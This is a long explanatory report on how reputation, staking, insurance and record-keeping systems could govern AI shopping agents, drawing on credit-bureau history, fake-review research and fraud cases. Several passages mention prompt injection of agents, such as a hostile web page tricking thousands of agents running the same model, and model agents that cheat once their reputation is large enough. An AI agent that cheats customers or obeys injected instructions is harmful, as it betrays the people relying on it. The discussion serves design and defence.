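AgentValve addresses fakes whose scores add up by treating trust as a limited amount of credit and reserving some of it for every payment. If honest agents have extended $15 of trust to an attacker with 100 fakes, the first fake that receives a $15 payment uses all of it, and the other 99 get nothing. Good feedback makes the credit available again, and bad feedback cancels it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, losses stayed within the limit.

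Because bad feedback cancels credit, attackers could destroy the trust that honest agents have in one another by buying from honest sellers and complaining falsely. In AgentValve, an outside buyer's payments can pass through honest agents only after the buyer has paid honest sellers and left good feedback. The system also limits how many links a payment can pass through. With a maximum of four, each dollar an attacker has paid to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

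Zhang and colleagues put the cost of admitting a common payment through AgentValve at $0.04 to $0.21. This would be reasonable for someone buying a coffee grinder, but not for the one-cent payments typical of x402. Someone must also choose the trusted agents that all the credit starts from, so the system is less open than the registry it is meant to protect.

Another defence against false complaints is to lower the reputation of whoever files them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) compares three ways to do this. If each true report counts once in the reporter's favour and each false one counts once against, somebody who lies in 10% of their reports ends up with a score of 0.90. If each lie counts five times, the score settles at about 0.64. Under both rules, a reporter can keep lying at the same rate indefinitely without the score falling further. Only the third rule, which increases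 the penalty with every lie, makes the score keep falling. Under that rule, a reporter who doubles the number of lies needs about four times as many true reports to stay above a given score, compared with twice as many under the other two.

All three rules depend on somebody detecting false reports. Detecting one is easy if the grinder's tracking number shows a delivery, but hard if the complaint is that the agent was rude or the quote took too long.

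### Paid reviews

Proof of payment is weakest against sellers who reimburse their reviewers. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied sellers who recruited Amazon customers through private Facebook groups. A customer bought the product at the normal price and left a five-star review. The seller then refunded the money through another service, so Amazon saw a real purchase by a real person.

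Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of the products were poor. Amazon eventually deleted many of the reviews, but only after an average of more than 100 days, when the sellers had already profited.

Agents could make such schemes cheaper to run. An operator could have its agents buy from a thousand shops and pay any shop that reported a good experience with them, all without writing to a person. The payment would leave a trace only if it went through a payment company that could see both it and the original purchase. In 2024 the FTC banned buying and selling fake reviews and gave itself the power to seek fines, but it has to find the buyer before it can seek one.

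### How people game credit scores

Credit bureaus accept reports only from lenders and other approved furnishers, so a borrower can't open 50 wallets and use them to submit good reports about themselves. Fraudsters have had to get real lenders to report misleading information instead.

One way to fake a good credit record is to pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account. An American cardholder can add an *authorized user*, whose credit file then usually shows the whole history of the account. In the 2000s, companies began selling this status to people who never received a card and often never learned whose account it was. Avery, Brevoort and Canner, in *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2013), found that the practice could raise scores substantially, especially for people with short or thin files.

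FICO announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorized users. The change would also have removed the history of people who honestly shared an account, and American rules require lenders to consider accounts that married couples share. FICO reversed the decision in 2008 and said it had found a way to reduce the benefit of rented places while still counting family members. The trade continued, and in 2020 the FTC settled a case against BoostMyScore, which the FTC said had charged from $325 to $4,000 for a place.

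A record keeper for agents would have the same difficulty with vouching, because a charity that vouches for a newcomer it knows and a firm that sells endorsements to anyone would produce identical entries. This is another reason to make those who vouch share the risk. A cardholder who rents a stranger a place on the account risks nothing if the stranger defaults on other debts.

A more ambitious fraud is to invent a borrower. The fraudster combines a real Social Security number, often a child's, with a made-up name and date of birth, and applies for a loan. The lender refuses because the credit bureau has no file on this person, but the lender's inquiry can lead the bureau to create one. After more applications, a lender issues a card with a low limit. The fraudster pays the bills on time, may also pay to be added to someone else's older account, and waits for the limits to rise before borrowing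 as much as possible and disappearing.

In 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people with running such a scheme. The group had invented more than 7,000 people, obtained tens of thousands of cards and caused at least $200 million in losses. According to the prosecutors, it also fed the bureaus false information about how creditworthy these people were. Fraudsters who control some of a credit bureau's furnishers can attack it the same way they can attack ERC-8004, by inventing borrowers and submitting good reports about them.

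The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites an estimate that invented borrowers cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, and another that ordinary fraud models missed 85% to 95% of them. The models look for signs of a stolen identity, such as a victim who disputes a debt. An invented person never disputes one, and a child whose Social Security number was used may not apply for credit, and so discover the fraud, for another ten years.

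Since 2020, banks have been able to ask the Social Security Administration, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, number and date of birth match. The answer comes from the office that issued the number, so a file built on earlier lies can't affect it. The check catches an invented name paired with a child's number, but not a thief who has all three details of a real person. A registry for agents could likewise confirm an operator's details with the government office that registered the company, though a company with a straw owner would pass.

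## Letting a record expire, abandoning it or selling it

An operator that can leave a bad record behind doesn't have to fake a good one. With **expiry**, a record keeper removes old entries on a schedule that applies to everyone. In **whitewashing**, an operator drops a name with a bad record and starts again under a new name. In the **sale of a name**, a buyer takes over an operator's name and good record.

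An operator whose agents placed forty bad orders might have a complaint on its record. Once the complaint expires, the operator keeps its name but shops no longer see the complaint. If the operator switches to a new name (whitewashing), the complaint stays on file under the abandoned name. If it buys another operator's name, shops see years of honest dealings in which it had no part. The record keeper decides when entries expire and can weigh the drawbacks, but operators can change or sell names without its permission.

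### When old entries disappear

American credit bureaus must stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad entries, such as missed payments, after seven. Good entries can stay. The limits don't apply when somebody wants to borrow $150,000 or more. They also bind only the bureaus. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, notes that a lender that recorded a bankruptcy itself can apparently keep using it.

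Musto tracked the credit files of about 44,000 people with a past bankruptcy to see what changed when the entry was removed. The law sets the removal date years in advance, so a sudden change at that point is unlikely to come from a new job or a recovery from illness. Former bankrupts whose scores were just below the national median moved ahead of 19% of the population on average, and their card limits rose by about $1,800. Those with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably because the rest of their credit history was also bad.

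Among 96 people whom Musto could follow month by month, the gain was gone within a year, and after 18 months their scores were worse than their pre-deletion scores would have predicted. In a larger group, people whose entry had been deleted later owed about $8,200 more than others with similar earlier scores and debts, and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse", because lenders lost useful information and then lent too much. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, found the same early rise in scores, card limits and card balances among 246,000 people whose bad entries disappeared after seven years.

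These results describe the people whose entries were deleted, but deletion may also affect everyone else, since lenders that can't tell who has defaulted have to treat more people as if they might have. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in Chile in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*. In February 2012 a law made credit bureaus hide the existing defaults of everyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. It cleared the files of 2.8 million people, 21% of all adults.

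Liberman and colleagues estimated how the deletion changed each borrower's risk as a bank would see it. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among the larger number who now looked riskier. The two groups together borrowed 3.5% less. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to about 31%. The people who lost most had never defaulted, but they were poorer than average and had borrowed little, so they looked like people who had defaulted. These figures leave out any benefits outside the credit market, such as better access to jobs.

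American credit bureaus removed court judgments and other public records except bankruptcies from credit files in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits rose by 6% for people who had such an entry removed, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had one, credit moved away from groups in which these entries were common.

A change in Sweden did less harm. The main Swedish bureau used to delete entries for unpaid debts once a year, so they stayed on file for 42 months on average. From October 2003 it deleted each entry after exactly 36 months. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) found that lenders began to demand better scores once the government announced the change. People whose entries were deleted sooner also defaulted somewhat more often. But defaults in the whole population didn't rise, and two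 years after a deletion people's scores were still better than before it.

The Swedish results may differ from Musto's because a Swedish entry could concern a parking ticket or a forgotten $13 bill, which is much weaker evidence about somebody than a bankruptcy. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, reports that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of a deletion. A record keeper for agents could therefore delete minor failures early with little harm. If it deleted frauds just as early, shops would grow warier of every agent with a short record, and honest newcomers would lose out, as Chile's poorer borrowers did.

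An old entry can also be useful for one decision but not another. *Bad Credit, No Problem* found that bankruptcies no longer visible on credit reports still predicted trouble with credit, but did not predict how people did at work. Similarly, an agent's disputed charges might matter to a shop but not to an office that handles parking appeals.

### A clock for software that keeps changing

Seven years is a long time to keep a complaint on an agent's record when its operator replaces the model every four months. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) studies a market in which sellers switch between good and bad over time, and its reasoning also applies to agents that buy.

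Suppose operators replace their models three times a year on average, at random times, and each new version has a 70% chance of being reliable, whatever the last one was like. An agent that fails today is unreliable now, and the chance that it is reliable climbs to 44% after four months and 67% after a year but never passes 70%. A workshop that makes $60 on a good order and loses $220 on a bad one needs at least a 79% chance that the agent is reliable. If complaints never expire, the workshop will never deal with this agent again. Every agent eventually has a bad version and receives a complaint, so trade stops, even though 70% of the agents are reliable at any moment.

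Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose keeping complaints for a long but limited time and deleting praise quickly. While a complaint lasts, shops can tell an agent that recently failed from one with no record, so agents without records are worth a try. Lasting praise has the opposite effect, because it separates out the reliable agents and makes those without records a worse bet. American credit law does nearly the reverse of what they propose, removing bad entries and letting good ones stay. An earlier model by Elul and Gottardi supports the American approach, but it deals with how hard borrowers try to repay, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo mainly study how a market finds out who has changed. Their warning also applies only where the average trader isn't worth dealing with, since many different rules will work if nearly all agents are reliable.

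Since an agent's record describes several things at once, no single time limit suits all of it.

| Entry | When it should stop counting |
|---|---|
| Mistake that came from the model | When somebody has verified that the operator replaced the model |
| Successful prompt injection | When the agent withstands the same attack in a test |
| Successful order | Gradually, over the life of one or two model versions |
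| Fraud by the operator | After a fixed number of years, however often the model changes |

Verifying a model change matters because an operator could otherwise clear its record just by announcing one. Fraud records need a limit in years because a software update doesn't change who owns the company. The studies of credit files don't establish an exact number, and national rules range from three years in Sweden to seven or ten in the United States.

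A record keeper might measure expiry in orders instead of years, but this would favour large operators. An operator with 3,000 orders a year would reach 300 in about five weeks, while an agent run from home with one order a week would need nearly six years. The large operator could also shorten its wait by placing hundreds of tiny orders.

There is a case for hiding the date on which a penalty ends. Bhaskar and Thomas, in *The Design of Credit Information Systems*, examine a credit market in which defaulters should be shut out temporarily. A defaulter whose penalty is nearly over will soon have a clean record to protect, so a lender is tempted to lend early. If every lender does so, the penalty no longer deters default, and in their model no lending survives when lenders have perfect information about the past. Giving lenders coarser information works better. A shop could likewise see that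 a penalty is in force but not when it ends.

None of these rules works well on a blockchain, where old entries stay public permanently. Xu even proposes "negative credentials", signed statements of an agent's misconduct meant to have lasting consequences. A record keeper could leave old entries out of its score, but anyone else could still look them up.

### Why free names make newcomers pay

Instead of waiting for a bad record to expire, an operator can abandon it the same day by taking a new name, which is called whitewashing. If a new name costs nothing and shops treat it as well as an old one, an operator can file a false $220 dispute, change its name and do it again. Shops can make this unprofitable only by treating new names badly enough that the operator loses at least $220 by starting over.

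Friedman and Resnick use the term "paying dues" for a system in which newcomers accept poor treatment from established traders until they have earned a good record. Traders then stay honest because taking a new name would mean being treated poorly again. But a shop can't tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so it treats both poorly. If 950 of 1,000 new agents are honest, and each agent must lose $220 before shops trust it, the honest ones lose $209,000 in total to deter the other 50.

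A market that trusted every newcomer until one of them cheated would eventually stop trusting all newcomers, because somebody would break a promise by accident. Friedman and Resnick model traders who meet at random, have limited lifetimes and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that with many traders, no stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than paying dues. The burden on honest newcomers comes from letting people shed their names, so better scoring can't remove it.

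An entry fee is another form of dues. Newcomers who pay $220 can be fully trusted at once, and somebody receives the money, whereas months of refused orders benefit nobody. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee keeps out people who would gain little from the market. A customer who expects to save $150 by using an agent won't pay $220 to register it.

Graded access, which lets a new agent spend more after each batch of good orders, also requires newcomers to earn trust, but an operator can do this ahead of time. It could register 20 names today, place a small order under each one every week, and keep them in reserve. When one name received a complaint, the operator could switch to another that already had months of good history. Waiting periods are therefore weaker than fees or deposits against a patient cheat, because building a history for 20 names takes no longer than building one.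 A record keeper can look for bank accounts and delivery addresses that the names share, though a wrong match would put one operator's complaints in another's file.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Gatta and colleagues ask when an agent would do better to burn a good reputation than to keep it. In their model, customers entrust more business to agents with higher scores and longer records. In each period the agent either does the work and earns a fee, or takes part of the money and starts again. The immediate gain from cheating, compared with one more honest period, is

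(θ − f − κS) × v − κR.

Here v is the business that customers entrust to the agent, θ is the share the agent can take, and f is the share it would have earned as an honest fee. κS is the stake, also a share of the business, and κR is the cost of starting again. The formula omits the costs of tying up the stake and providing good service, which an agent saves by cheating.

With made-up values of θ = 0.6, f = 0.05 and κR = $20, the gain depends heavily on how much business the agent has attracted.

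| Business entrusted | Gain with no stake | Gain with a stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$3.50 | −$18.50 |
| $200 | $90 | −$10 |
| $1,000 | $530 | $30 |

A new agent with $30 of business would lose by cheating, but a trusted agent with $1,000 of business would gain $530. A good reputation therefore gives an agent a reason to cheat as well as something to lose. A record keeper that scored agents only on past conduct would give its best score to the agent that could steal the most.

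Honesty can pay only because of later fees, which the table omits. Suppose for simplicity that honest work doesn't change the agent's reputation and that a newcomer attracts almost no business. An honest agent then earns five cents per period on each dollar entrusted to it. If next period's dollar is worth 90 cents today, those fees are worth 50 cents (0.05/0.1), which is less than the 60 cents the agent could take now. Even after paying $20 to restart, the agent gains by cheating if it has more than $200 of business. If next period's dollar is worth 95 cents today, the fees are worth a dollar, and cheating doesn't pay however much business the agent has.

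Counting the later fees also reduces the required stake. In the 90-cent case, a stake of a tenth of the business removes the temptation to cheat, because the agent could then keep only 50 cents on the dollar by cheating. An operator about to leave the market has no later fees to lose and never pays the cost of starting again, so its stake would have to be 0.55 of the business (0.6 − 0.05). Record keepers can seldom tell which operators plan to leave.

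A stake can also weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest operator bears the cost of tying up the money every period, while a cheat loses the money once. If tying up a dollar costs three cents a period, the total in the 90-cent case is 30 cents, well below the dollar a cheat would forfeit. At more than ten cents a period, the total exceeds a dollar, and a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations barely change, a larger stake never makes cheating pay where honesty paid before, provided that tying up the stake never costs more than the fees bring in.

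They also solved the full model by computer, letting both the score and the length of the record change over time. Raising the stake generally shrank the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. In one case where reputations changed slowly, raising the stake in steps from zero to 0.3 eventually eliminated that range. The simple calculation was accurate when each period's new ratings counted for 0.1% of the reputation, and became less accurate as their weight rose to 10% and 20%.

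In this model, a cheat that had to start again under a new name was usually easier to deter than one that kept its old name with a lower score. A new name attracts very little business, so the cheat loses a lot by whitewashing, which is supposed to be its escape. An agent that keeps its name also keeps its long record. A record keeper therefore shouldn't let a thousand good orders dilute a proven fraud, as the beta formula would.

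Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never leads an honest agent to put more effort into its service and can lead it to put in less, because the agent has to tie up money to take on extra business, which makes that business less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

These conclusions rest on strong assumptions, and the numbers are illustrative, not from a real market. The analysis assumes that nobody fakes ratings and that they depend only on service quality, so an honest agent never gets an undeserved complaint and cheating always damages or ends the old reputation. It also assumes that the agent chooses what is best for it over an unlimited future, although an operator that needs money this month may not. The warning about trusted agents seems more reliable than any particular stake, because it requires only that a good reputation attracts more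 money than the agent's fees can match.

Another possible remedy is to reduce what the agent can take, which requires no deposit from the agent. If a third party held customers' payments until the work was done, θ might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. The gain at $1,000 of business would then be $30, the same as with a stake of 0.5.

### Buying somebody else's good name

A seller that plans to retire can profit from its reputation without cheating anyone by selling its name. Steven Tadelis analysed this trade in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, customers can't see when a business changes hands, and some good names go to incompetent owners, although competent owners seem the natural buyers because they can keep the names good. If only competent owners bought good names, customers would trust those names completely, and an incompetent owner would profit from buying one.

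Trade in names still has a benefit, because an owner who can sell a name on retirement has a reason to behave well until the last day, when reputation otherwise has the least effect. eBay buyers paid an established postcard dealer a premium of 8.1%. At that premium, a name that makes one $220 sale per period is worth about $178 over time, and a retiring owner who cheats gives up the chance to sell the name for around that price. But a fraudster could also buy the name for $178, keep the money from a single $220 sale without delivering, and come out $42 ahead. With ten such orders open at once, the gain would be about $2,000.

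An agent's name can be easier to trade than a shop's. ERC-8004 represents each agent by an ERC-721 token, a unique item on a blockchain that its owner can transfer to another account, and the feedback belongs to the agent's number. The public ledger shows the transfer, which removes the secrecy that Tadelis assumed. A shop's software could therefore count only the ratings since the last transfer. The owner can hide the sale by selling the private key that controls the account instead. The buyer must trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key, so a careful buyer would prefer to buy the company that holds it.

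*Soulbound* tokens can't move between accounts. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, considers them as part of a response to people who abuse others online and then discard their accounts. Making agents' tokens soulbound would stop open sales of them, but the owner could still sell the account's key or the company.

Many sales are honest, and wiping the record at each one would throw away good evidence. If the new owner keeps the same model, prompt and tools, the old orders still help predict the agent's mistakes, though not the new owner's honesty. The record could show shops "799 good orders under the previous owner, 12 under this one". Complaints should stay with the agent and also follow the old owner. Otherwise an operator could escape them by selling the agent to a new company it owns.

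Disclosing a sale makes a name worth less to a buyer, who can't pass as the old owner. A retiring owner therefore has less to lose by cheating in the last week. Disclosure still seems worthwhile for agents, because a fraudster who bought a trusted name could otherwise place hundreds of orders before the first complaint arrived.

### Stakes, bonds and insurance

A financial guarantee can make up for a name that is easy to discard. A *stake* is the operator's own deposit. With a *surety bond*, another company promises to pay the victim up to a fixed sum if the operator doesn't, and can then claim the money back from the operator. With *liability insurance*, the insurer pays the victim and usually bears the loss.

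| | Who bears the loss in the end | Effect on deliberate fraud | Who has trouble getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | The operator | Deters it if the stake exceeds the gain | Operators without cash |
| Bond | The operator, if the bond company can recover the money | Deters operators who have something to lose | Operators with poor credit or no history |
| Insurance | The insurer | Little, since policies usually exclude fraud by the policyholder | Operators whose risks an insurer can't estimate |

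A stake works even against an operator that nobody can identify, because someone else already holds the money. But, like a newcomer's deposit, it is hardest on people without savings, and the amount grows with the business. If every $220 order ties up $220 for six weeks, an operator with 3,000 orders a year must have roughly $76,000 staked at any time, which may be more than an honest two-person start-up can raise.

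Xu suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputation instead, losing it if they default. This would spare them the deposit, but the victim would receive nothing. It would also do little to deter default where names are easy to replace, since an agent planning to abandon its name would give up its reputation anyway.

A bond needs much less cash. At a yearly premium of 3%, a $220 bond would cost $6.60 a year. The bond company charges so little because it expects to recover what it pays out from the operator, so it checks the operator's finances first. This moves the vetting of strangers from the workshop to a specialist with money at risk. But it again excludes operators with no credit history, and if the operator is a shell company with a straw owner, the bond company may have nobody to collect from.

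Insurance is suited to accidents, such as a prompt injection that causes a grinder to be sent to the wrong address. An insured operator has less reason to prevent accidents, unless it must pay part of each loss or a higher premium after a claim. The insurer can also require spending caps and tests before it issues a policy.

Agents pose an unusual problem for insurers because many of them run the same model. If 10,000 insured agents each have an independent 1% chance of a $220 claim in a year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $22,000, and will rarely see many more. If one hostile web page tricks all 10,000 on the same day, the insurer owes $2.2 million. The insurer could limit how many policies it sells for one model, but only if it knows which model each agent runs. Last year's claims are also a poor guide to next year's because models are replaced often.

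All three require somebody to decide whether misconduct occurred. Xu's design gives this role to a smart contract, which releases payment once an agent supplies mathematical proof that it finished the job. That can work for a computation, but a program on a blockchain can't detect whether a coffee grinder arrived broken.

Under ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026 that Gatta and colleagues describe, the client puts the payment in escrow, the agent submits its work, and an *evaluator* decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. The evaluator may favour whichever side chose it, in the hope of more work. Choosing the evaluator at random from a list that both sides accept would reduce this bias, but not honest mistakes.

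Honest mistakes by evaluators can ruin a system of stakes. An operator might earn 5%, or $11, on each $220 order and stake $220 on it. If evaluators wrongly take the stake after one honest order in 100, the operator loses an average of $2.20 an order, a fifth of its earnings. If they take it after one in 20, honest work earns nothing. If evaluators also miss half of all frauds, the stake has to double to $440 to cancel a cheat's $220 gain, and honest work then earns nothing at one mistake in 40 honest orders.

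## Who keeps the records and who oversees them

An evaluator who wrongly takes an operator's stake does less harm if somebody else can overturn the ruling. The same is true of a record keeper, whose mistakes can affect an agent at every shop that consults the keeper. The kinds of mistakes a record keeper tends to make depend largely on who pays it and who can hold it to account.

### Four kinds of record keeper

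A **private bureau** collects reports and sells scores, as credit bureaus do for borrowers. A **network**, such as Visa or Cloudflare, already carries payments or web traffic and adds checks on agents. An **open protocol** is a set of published rules that anyone's software can follow. One such protocol, ERC-8004, includes a shared record of ratings, while another, Web Bot Auth, keeps no record. A government runs a **public registry** or appoints someone to run it.

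| | Who pays | Who sees the data | Whom a victim can sue | What it gains from being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bureau | Shops and banks | The bureau and its customers | The bureau | Fewer complaints about missed fraud, if it is too strict |
| Network | Shops and banks | The network, and its customers in part | The network | More payment fees if it is too lenient, more demand for protection if it is too strict |
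| Open protocol with a shared record | Whoever posts an entry | Anyone | Often only the person who posted the entry | Nothing, though people who post false entries may gain |
| Public registry | Taxpayers or operators | Officials, and the public in part | The government, within limits | Less blame for admitting a bad agent, if it is too strict |

Credit bureaus sell their reports mainly to lenders. A lender that loses money because a report missed a default can buy from another bureau next time, but a borrower whose file contains a false entry can't move that file to another bureau. American bureaus became accountable to the people they described only when the Fair Credit Reporting Act required it.

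A bureau that scores agents would have shops as its customers, while the buyers who use those agents would be outsiders. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are fraudulent. With a strict score, shops block 8 of the frauds and 50 honest orders. With a lenient one, they block 6 frauds and 10 honest orders. If each fraud costs a shop $220 and each honest order earns it $60, the strict score costs the shops $3,440 in total and the lenient one $1,480. But shops notice only the frauds that get through, which cost $440 under the strict score and $880 under the lenient one. Shops that judged the bureau by those losses would choose the strict score, unknowingly losing more money and turning away 40 more honest customers.

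Charging the operators would push the errors the other way, toward overly favorable records. Investors originally paid for bond ratings, but since the 1970s the issuers have mostly paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agencies gave top grades to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed. An operator choosing among several bureaus would likewise prefer a generous one.

Services can also do without a shared record keeper. Loosemore recommends that each service check agents itself and keep its own records. A mistake then stays in one service's files, but each service learns nothing from what happened at the others.

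### Experian Agent Trust

The most developed bureau for agents belongs to one of the three big American credit bureaus. Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust on April 30 as a "Know Your Agent" framework. For the coffee grinder, it would work roughly like this:

1. Experian verifies the customer's identity and payment method.
2. A service called Human to Agent Binding creates a lasting link between the customer, the customer's device and the shopping agent.
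3. The agent finds a grinder and the customer approves the purchase.
4. Experian issues an Agent Trust Token for the order, which combines identity, consent and the risk of fraud in one signal.
5. The workshop's software, or a network acting for it, uses the token to accept, challenge or block the order.

Alongside the tokens, Experian keeps an Agent Registry with "dynamic trust scoring", which rates agents on their behaviour and other signs of risk. Experian's product page, *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, defines KYA to include whether an agent has behaved legitimately over time.

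Other companies enforce the checks. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops verify the agent, Cloudflare applies the checks before a request reaches the shop, and the start-up Skyfire supplies a standard format for information about agents. The web-security company Akamai joined in May. Its job, according to The Paypers, is to make sure that only verified agents and users can reach a shop's systems. Fastly, which does similar work, joined in July.

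A token issued at checkout can't show whether someone has hijacked the agent since. DataDome, which joined on October 1, therefore monitors the agent's behavior throughout its visit and keeps updating its assessment. According to *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026), the announcement gave no price, start date, first customer or technical specification for the combined service. DataDome says it stops more than 20,000 attacks a second across all its customers, or about 1.7 billion a day. If one in a thousand of those were an honest request, DataDome would be wrongly stopping 1.7 million requests a day.

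DataDome also uses Experian's signals in its own assessments. If those assessments feed into Experian's score, a single suspicion could count twice, and a shop might mistake it for two independent warnings.

Experian has published much more information for shops than for the people and agents it scores. Its product page tells businesses they can approve agents they know to be good and "challenge or block the ones you can't verify". The page also promises consumers "visibility and control" but doesn't explain how they get either. It mentions disputes only as something a business's staff handle, using Agent Trust's records as evidence. Neither the page nor the April announcement describes how a customer or operator could see a score, learn what lowered it or have a mistake corrected. They also don't explain how long bad entries last or what happens to a score when the operator changes the model.

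Experian may have procedures that it hasn't described there, and it has handled disputes over credit files for decades. But the product page advertises an estimated $19 billion in fraud losses that its services helped clients avoid in 2025, and gives no figure for honest customers whom those clients turned away.

Experian also wants a continuous history of who the user is and how the agent behaves. If an agent serves only one person, a score based on that history might count as a consumer report, which would give that person the right to see and dispute it.

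### The case against a bureau for agents

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* argues that companies are building the bureau before its safeguards. A private firm will hold a file on each agent and compute a score by a method that outsiders can't inspect or appeal. The essay estimates that restraining this model for human borrowers took fifty years and several laws. Counting from Tappan's agency in 1841 to the FCRA, it took almost 130. For agents, the networks that can turn a low score into a refusal are already in place.

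A bank or carmaker outside the United States would also worry about having its agents' history held by an American company under American law, and about paying for access to a system it couldn't run itself. The payments company Nuvei has announced its own registry with risk scores, and according to the essay, more will probably follow, perhaps including Chinese and European ones. An operator might then have to dispute the same false complaint with several registries.

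The essay discloses that its author's venture, Agentcy Labs, sells part of the proposed remedy. The venture assesses who controls an agent's systems and under which country's law, and logs decisions about whether to trust them. The essay identifies these same services as gaps in the market, so its account of what is missing deserves some caution. Its complaint about appeals is easier to check, and Experian's two pages support it to the extent that they describe no way to appeal.

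The essay would replace the single score with separate grades for five questions: who is acting, on whose authority, how it has behaved, who controls its systems, and who answers when it fails. The workshop might then see that an agent has a high grade for identity but a low one for conduct. A single score could be the same for that agent as for an honest one on a new phone. The question about control matters less to the workshop, which has little reason to care which country's servers an order for a grinder came from.

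The essay also proposes that agents carry signed credentials instead of having a bureau keep scores on them. This works well for identity and permission, which an agent has every reason to show, but badly for conduct, because an agent that carried its own record could leave out complaints. Either someone else has to hold the complaints, or the agent has to prove that it has left nothing out, as anonymous users do in zk-promises.

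Another proposal is to keep a permanent public log of every downgrade, so that operators could see and contest it. That suits a large company's agent, but for an assistant with one user, the log would make that person's failures public, and a mistaken downgrade would stay visible even after someone corrected it.

### Separating the evidence from the verdict

The essay's most useful rule is that nobody should both supply the evidence on a question and decide the answer. Under Agent Trust, Experian links the customer to the agent, runs the registry, computes the score and sells the result. Web Bot Auth follows the rule by confirming who sent a request and leaving others to judge the sender.

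Experian could fairly say that it only advises a shop that reads its advice and makes the final decision itself. But a two-person workshop that leaves a network's default settings alone has in effect accepted the score as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took much the same view of banks that relied on SCHUFA's scores.

Credit reporting divides the work among several companies. Lenders supply the entries, bureaus store them, FICO provides a scoring formula, and another lender decides whether to lend. But when someone disputes a debt, the lender that reported it both supplies the evidence and, in practice, decides whether the entry is correct. A record keeper for agents that copied this structure could have the same problem in disputes, where separating the roles matters most.

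Applying the rule everywhere would be wasteful. If the workshop refuses an agent that cheated it last month, it supplies the evidence and gives the verdict itself, but the decision binds nobody else. Letting it do both is dangerous when its complaint lowers a score that hundreds of shops use. A record keeper could therefore accept ordinary reports automatically and send only disputed ones to an outside adjudicator. If one order in 100 led to a dispute and each ruling cost $40, the average cost would be 40 cents an order.

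The adjudicator also needs a source of income that doesn't depend on pleasing either side. If Experian chose and paid adjudicators, those who often ruled against it might lose work. Funding adjudication through a small fee on each query and assigning cases at random would reduce that pressure. These measures would not help if the adjudicator saw only the record keeper's summary, so the rule also requires giving the adjudicator both sides' original logs.

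### Whether a victim can sue

A bureau's defenders can reply that it has an address, assets and lawyers, while an open protocol such as ERC-8004 has none of these. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million after a coding error produced wrong credit scores, but nobody could collect such a sum from ERC-8004. If an unknown person posts a false rating there from a new wallet, the victim may have nobody to sue, and a court can't easily get the entry deleted from thousands of computers around the world.

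The reply holds for individuals whom a credit law protects, but it is weaker for companies, which the FCRA doesn't cover. A company with a false complaint on file would have to rely on defamation or contract law. The Vermont builder Greenmoss won its defamation case, but nine years passed between the false report and the Supreme Court's decision. An operator that loses an $11 fee on a refused grinder order won't bring such a case unless it can join many others in one lawsuit or has also lost a large part of its business.

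Even individuals can lose when they sue a credit bureau. Most of the people with false terrorist warnings in their TransUnion files lost because the bureau hadn't sent those warnings to anyone. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a bureau more reason to be careful with the reports it sells than to check the files behind them.

The comparison also leaves out the companies that decide how to use an open protocol. When Cloudflare blocks an agent whose signature fails a Web Bot Auth check, that is Cloudflare's decision, and the agent's operator can complain to the company or sue it. A company that turned ERC-8004's ratings into a score and sold it to shops would be a bureau too, wherever its data came from. Someone is responsible unless the record itself is wrong and nobody can identify who wrote it.

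Courts can often order a government registry to reconsider a decision, but damages are harder to get. The US government, for example, has kept its immunity from most claims for libel and misrepresentation. But a 1974 US law lets individuals see many of the records that federal agencies hold about them and ask for corrections, which is more than Experian has described for Agent Trust.

### What governments had done by late 2026

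Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no country had rules on who is liable for what an autonomous agent does. Governments have since published more about identifying agents, but little of it is binding.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Rights against a record keeper |
|---|---|---|
| US identity project and standards initiative | No | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, companies that supply or use AI systems | None |
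| Singapore's guidance on agents | No | None |
| China's agent standards of June 2026 | Not yet | None described |
| China's planned security standard for agents | Not yet | Unknown |

In the United States, the main work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The project would cover agents inside a company but would at first leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, which excludes the workshop's problem. It is planned to produce a voluntary practice guide.

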